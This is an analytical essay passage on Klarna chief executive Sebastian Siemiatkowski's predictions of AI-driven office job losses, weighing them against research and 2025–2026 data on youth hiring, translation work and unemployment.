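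### Fewer than 2,000 by 2030

In early 2026 Siemiatkowski predicted that Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. Klarna already had a goal of 2,000 in 2024, with no deadline, and FXC Intelligence calculated that it would get there by the end of 2025 if it kept cutting jobs at the same rate. It still had 2,795 employees at that point. Attrition removes fewer people as a company gets smaller, so a 20% rate removes about 1,100 people from a workforce of 5,527 but about 560 from one of 2,795.

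Even so, the prediction is modest. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and Klarna hires nobody, 3,000 employees become 2,400 after one year, 1,920 after two and about 1,230 after four. To have just under 2,000 after four years, Klarna would need to hire about 260 people a year, more than it appears to have hired in 2025. The prediction is only "fewer than 2,000", so the real number could be much lower. But if Siemiatkowski expects it to be close to 2,000, he expects Klarna to replace about half of the people who leave.

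## From capability to unemployment: the forecast for office workers

Klarna could shrink through attrition rather than layoffs because the people who left could find work elsewhere. Siemiatkowski expects AI to shrink other companies' office staff too. If many employers stopped replacing people who left at the same time, there would be fewer jobs to move to, and the same method could cause unemployment across the economy.

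### The predictions

In June 2025 Siemiatkowski told the Times Tech Podcast that AI would affect white-collar jobs, which "usually leads to at least a recession in the short term". He didn't see how the world could avoid one. Hogg (2025), in *Klarna CEO predicts AI-driven job displacement will cause a recession*, also quotes his caveat that macroeconomic predictions are "like horoscopes". Siemiatkowski didn't say when the job losses would start, so a year without a recession doesn't prove him wrong.

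The word "usually" is doubtful. In past recessions, companies mostly cut jobs because they were selling less. A company that replaces workers with AI can produce as much as before, and the wages it saves go to shareholders as profit, to the remaining staff as higher pay or to customers as lower prices. A recession could still follow if the jobs disappeared quickly, because people who lose a salary cut their spending at once, while shareholders may save most of what they gain.

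This forecast is harder to dismiss as self-promotion than his claims about Klarna's chatbot. Klarna is a lender, and Siemiatkowski said on the same podcast that its credit losses really increase only when people lose their jobs. (He added that small loans make Klarna much less sensitive to the economy than a big bank.)

He also told Edgecliffe-Johnson that some Silicon Valley chief executives reassure audiences that new jobs will replace the old ones, but in private react with "Oh my God, the jobs are gone". He called this dishonest. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check the charge, and executives who panic in private may be wrong. Hogg says many executives have phoned Siemiatkowski to ask about "efficiencies", but those callers are likely to be the ones most interested in cutting staff.

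Many employers say such things openly. Fortune (2025) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 41% of employers planned to reduce staff whose skills were becoming less relevant by 2030. Siemiatkowski judges how serious his peers are about automation by following their headcounts on LinkedIn, which he calls a "bullsh*t detector". This test has the same weakness as Klarna's figures, because headcounts don't show why staff numbers fell.

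In October 2025 he raised the subject again, predicting a "massive shift coming to knowledge work" and complaining that his "tech bros" were avoiding the topic, according to Bloomberg's *AI Jobs Shock Is Coming and Firms Aren’t Ready, Klarna CEO Says* (2025). Fore points out in *AI enabled Klarna to halve its workforce* that a growing number of chief executives, including Ford's Jim Farley and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were already warning publicly about the shift.

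By February 2026 Siemiatkowski was describing himself as "more in Dario's camp". Dario Amodei had warned the year before that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Siemiatkowski agreed that there would be "a very big shift", but he didn't adopt those numbers in the remarks that Munis quotes. He expected "a lot of turmoil" in the shorter term and perhaps a "golden age of humanity" later, with AI doing more of the work and people free to do other things.

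Turmoil and a golden age are compatible if the gains eventually reach the people who lose their jobs. At Klarna, some of the gains went to the employees who stayed, whose compensation rose by nearly 50%. For everyone else, Siemiatkowski says "society will have to figure out" what to do, so his golden age depends on political decisions as well as better AI.

### Between a capable machine and a lost job

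Displacement means workers lose jobs, or don't get hired, because AI does the work. Even where AI can do the work, several things have to happen before it displaces anyone.

The AI has to be cheaper than the worker even after the employer pays someone to check its work. Suppose a translator needs eight hours to translate a document. An AI system drafts the translation in a minute for almost nothing, but a person then needs five hours to correct it. The employer saves only three of the eight hours, even though the AI drafted the whole translation.

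Companies also have to adopt AI, and so far many use it, but not extensively. Colliander (2026), in *Här slår AI mot jobben*, reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which 61% of service firms used AI. But in the median service firm only 17% of employees used it, and only about 15% of service firms had put significant resources into introducing it. Colliander thinks this limited use explains the lack of job losses better than the idea that AI doesn't affect employment. If that is right, low unemployment today is weak evidence against Siemiatkowski's forecast.

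Someone must also be legally responsible for the translation. EU laws have equal force in 24 languages, so a mistranslated sentence can change what the law requires in one country. An AI system can't take legal responsibility for that mistake, so an institution will want a person to approve the text. This protects some jobs, but one reviewer may be able to approve as much text as several translators used to write.

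Employment can grow even when AI replaces part of the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects: AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, and it can make workers more productive, which raises demand for labour. Suppose each translator produces twice as much and the price of a translation halves. If clients then order twice as much text, every translator still has a job. If they order only 50% more, a quarter of the translators are no longer needed.

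This only works if prices fall. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French companies in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected greater productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. Rising demand also helps workers only as long as each extra order requires some human work. If AI could do all the work, clients could order ten times as much without creating any jobs.

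Siemiatkowski accepts that new kinds of work will appear, but thinks they will come too late for the people who are no longer needed. Xataka On's *This Is Klarna's Sebastian Siemiatkowski* quotes him as saying that it isn't easy to tell a 55-year-old translator, "Don't worry, you're going to become a YouTube influencer."

That is a sensible point about retraining, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI can do every job. If AI can do every job, it can do the new ones too, and the translator's age makes little difference. His forecast is more plausible if AI can do much of today's office work, people keep an advantage in some other work, and moving between the two takes years.

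### The translator in Brussels

In October 2025 Siemiatkowski said of the translators in Brussels that "you don't need as many as we did", according to PYMNTS. The example suits his argument unusually well because the EU must publish its laws in all its official languages whatever the cost, so cheaper translation gives it little reason to order more. A manufacturer might instead start translating manuals that it used to leave in English.

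Translators are among the workers whose tasks AI can do. Costa (2026), in *IA générative*, reports that researchers at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris placed translators and interpreters among the French occupations with the highest AI exposure (how far current AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks). Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The most exposed group also includes journalists, word-processing operators and market analysts, so the 28% figure doesn't measure the change in hiring for translators alone.

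A 24-year-old translator looking for a first job appears to have more to fear from AI than the 55-year-old in Siemiatkowski's example, who already has one. The best evidence by age comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. For workers over 50, the gap was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

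This is an average over hundreds of occupations, and older translators may have done worse than other older workers. The data also cover only full-time employees. Many translators are freelancers, whose clients can send them less work without dismissing anyone.

A 55-year-old who does lose a job may have as much trouble as Siemiatkowski says. Economists at the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because unemployed workers found it harder to get new jobs there. Workers in those occupations were not losing or leaving jobs noticeably more often than other workers.

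### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), which is the gap that newspapers quote. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

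Total employment in the sample rose by 6% over the period, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The young workers' losses barely affect these totals, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and a little over half of them worked in exposed jobs. Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would amount to only about 1% of jobs in the sample.

The gap comes from reduced hiring, much as at Klarna. The rate at which young workers leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen.

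The pattern is similar in France, which also points to a limit on Klarna's method. Permanent hires of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by 28%, but departures from those jobs also fell, by 23%. If there were 100 hires and 100 departures a year before, there are now 72 and 77, a net loss of 5 workers. With departures still at 100, the loss would have been 28. People stay in their jobs when there are fewer others to move to, so an employer that relies on attrition takes longer to shrink. If enough companies copied Klarna's hiring freeze, fewer people would probably leave each of them, and some companies might turn to layoffs.

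In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, the French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also compared companies. They found no significant difference in total employment between those that said they used AI intensively and the rest. That doesn't rule out an effect, since companies that adopt AI may already have been growing faster.

### Is AI the cause?

Occupations with high AI exposure also employ more graduates, and more of their work can be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how much of the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds remained after they allowed for such differences. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

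| Allowing for | Companies in the data since 2018 | Companies in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, but education accounts for half of it or more. After adjusting for all three factors, the estimate is 8.0 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 19. The role of education is also hard to interpret. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it would hurt graduates most, and adjusting for education would remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

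The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler think that researchers have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. New employees are probably harder to train remotely, which would make companies reluctant to hire beginners for remote jobs. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that they studied 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. Once they separated the two explanations, the AI effect largely disappeared. Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, most of the gap they had found remained. Lambert and Schindler studied new hires, while Brynjolfsson's team studied total employment, and their disagreement is unresolved.

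Timing is another problem, because exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just a return to normal. They also found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. This is the best reason to suspect that AI is responsible, because education or interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

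Canadian evidence points more towards other causes. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of AI exposure. Mehdi and Frenette name the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States as possible reasons for recent trends. Another Statistics Canada study, published in November 2026 and covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which AI can't easily explain.

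I think AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat in the United States and France, but nobody can yet separate its effect from those of other causes.

### Unemployment so far

Fifteen months after Siemiatkowski's recession forecast, American job figures showed no sign of one. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted fewer planned job cuts in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of any year since 2022, and employers' hiring plans were the highest since 2023, as Colliander reports. In Canada, unemployment fell to 6.5% in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian youth found more work in June. Here’s which sectors are hiring* (2026). The rate would have to rise by more than half to reach the bottom of Amodei's range.

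Canada also shows that youth unemployment can rise without a recession. The rate averaged about 13.8% in 2025, well above its post-pandemic low, though Business Data Lab (2026) notes that this was roughly the average of the past 35 years.

In the first eight months of 2026, American employers attributed 116,175 planned job cuts to AI, about 22% of the total and more than they attributed to any other cause, though DG Trésor warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other motives. In the New York Fed's survey, 4% of service firms had laid people off because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, and about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. In Sweden, Siemiatkowski's home country, the job-transition organisation TRR studied about 50,000 dismissed office workers and found no sign that AI accounted for a growing share of dismissals.

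The "massive shift" in knowledge work that he predicted is therefore visible, if at all, mainly in who gets a first job. He gave no deadline, so it may still arrive.

Companies' forecasts are much milder than Amodei's. The French firms that Genre and Parpais describe expect AI to have a "moderately negative impact on employment" over the next three years. In a euro-area survey, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturers and service companies that use AI more intensively tend to expect their staff to grow faster. But a company can forecast only its own hiring. If it uses AI to win customers from its competitors, it may hire more people while the competitors cut more jobs than it adds.
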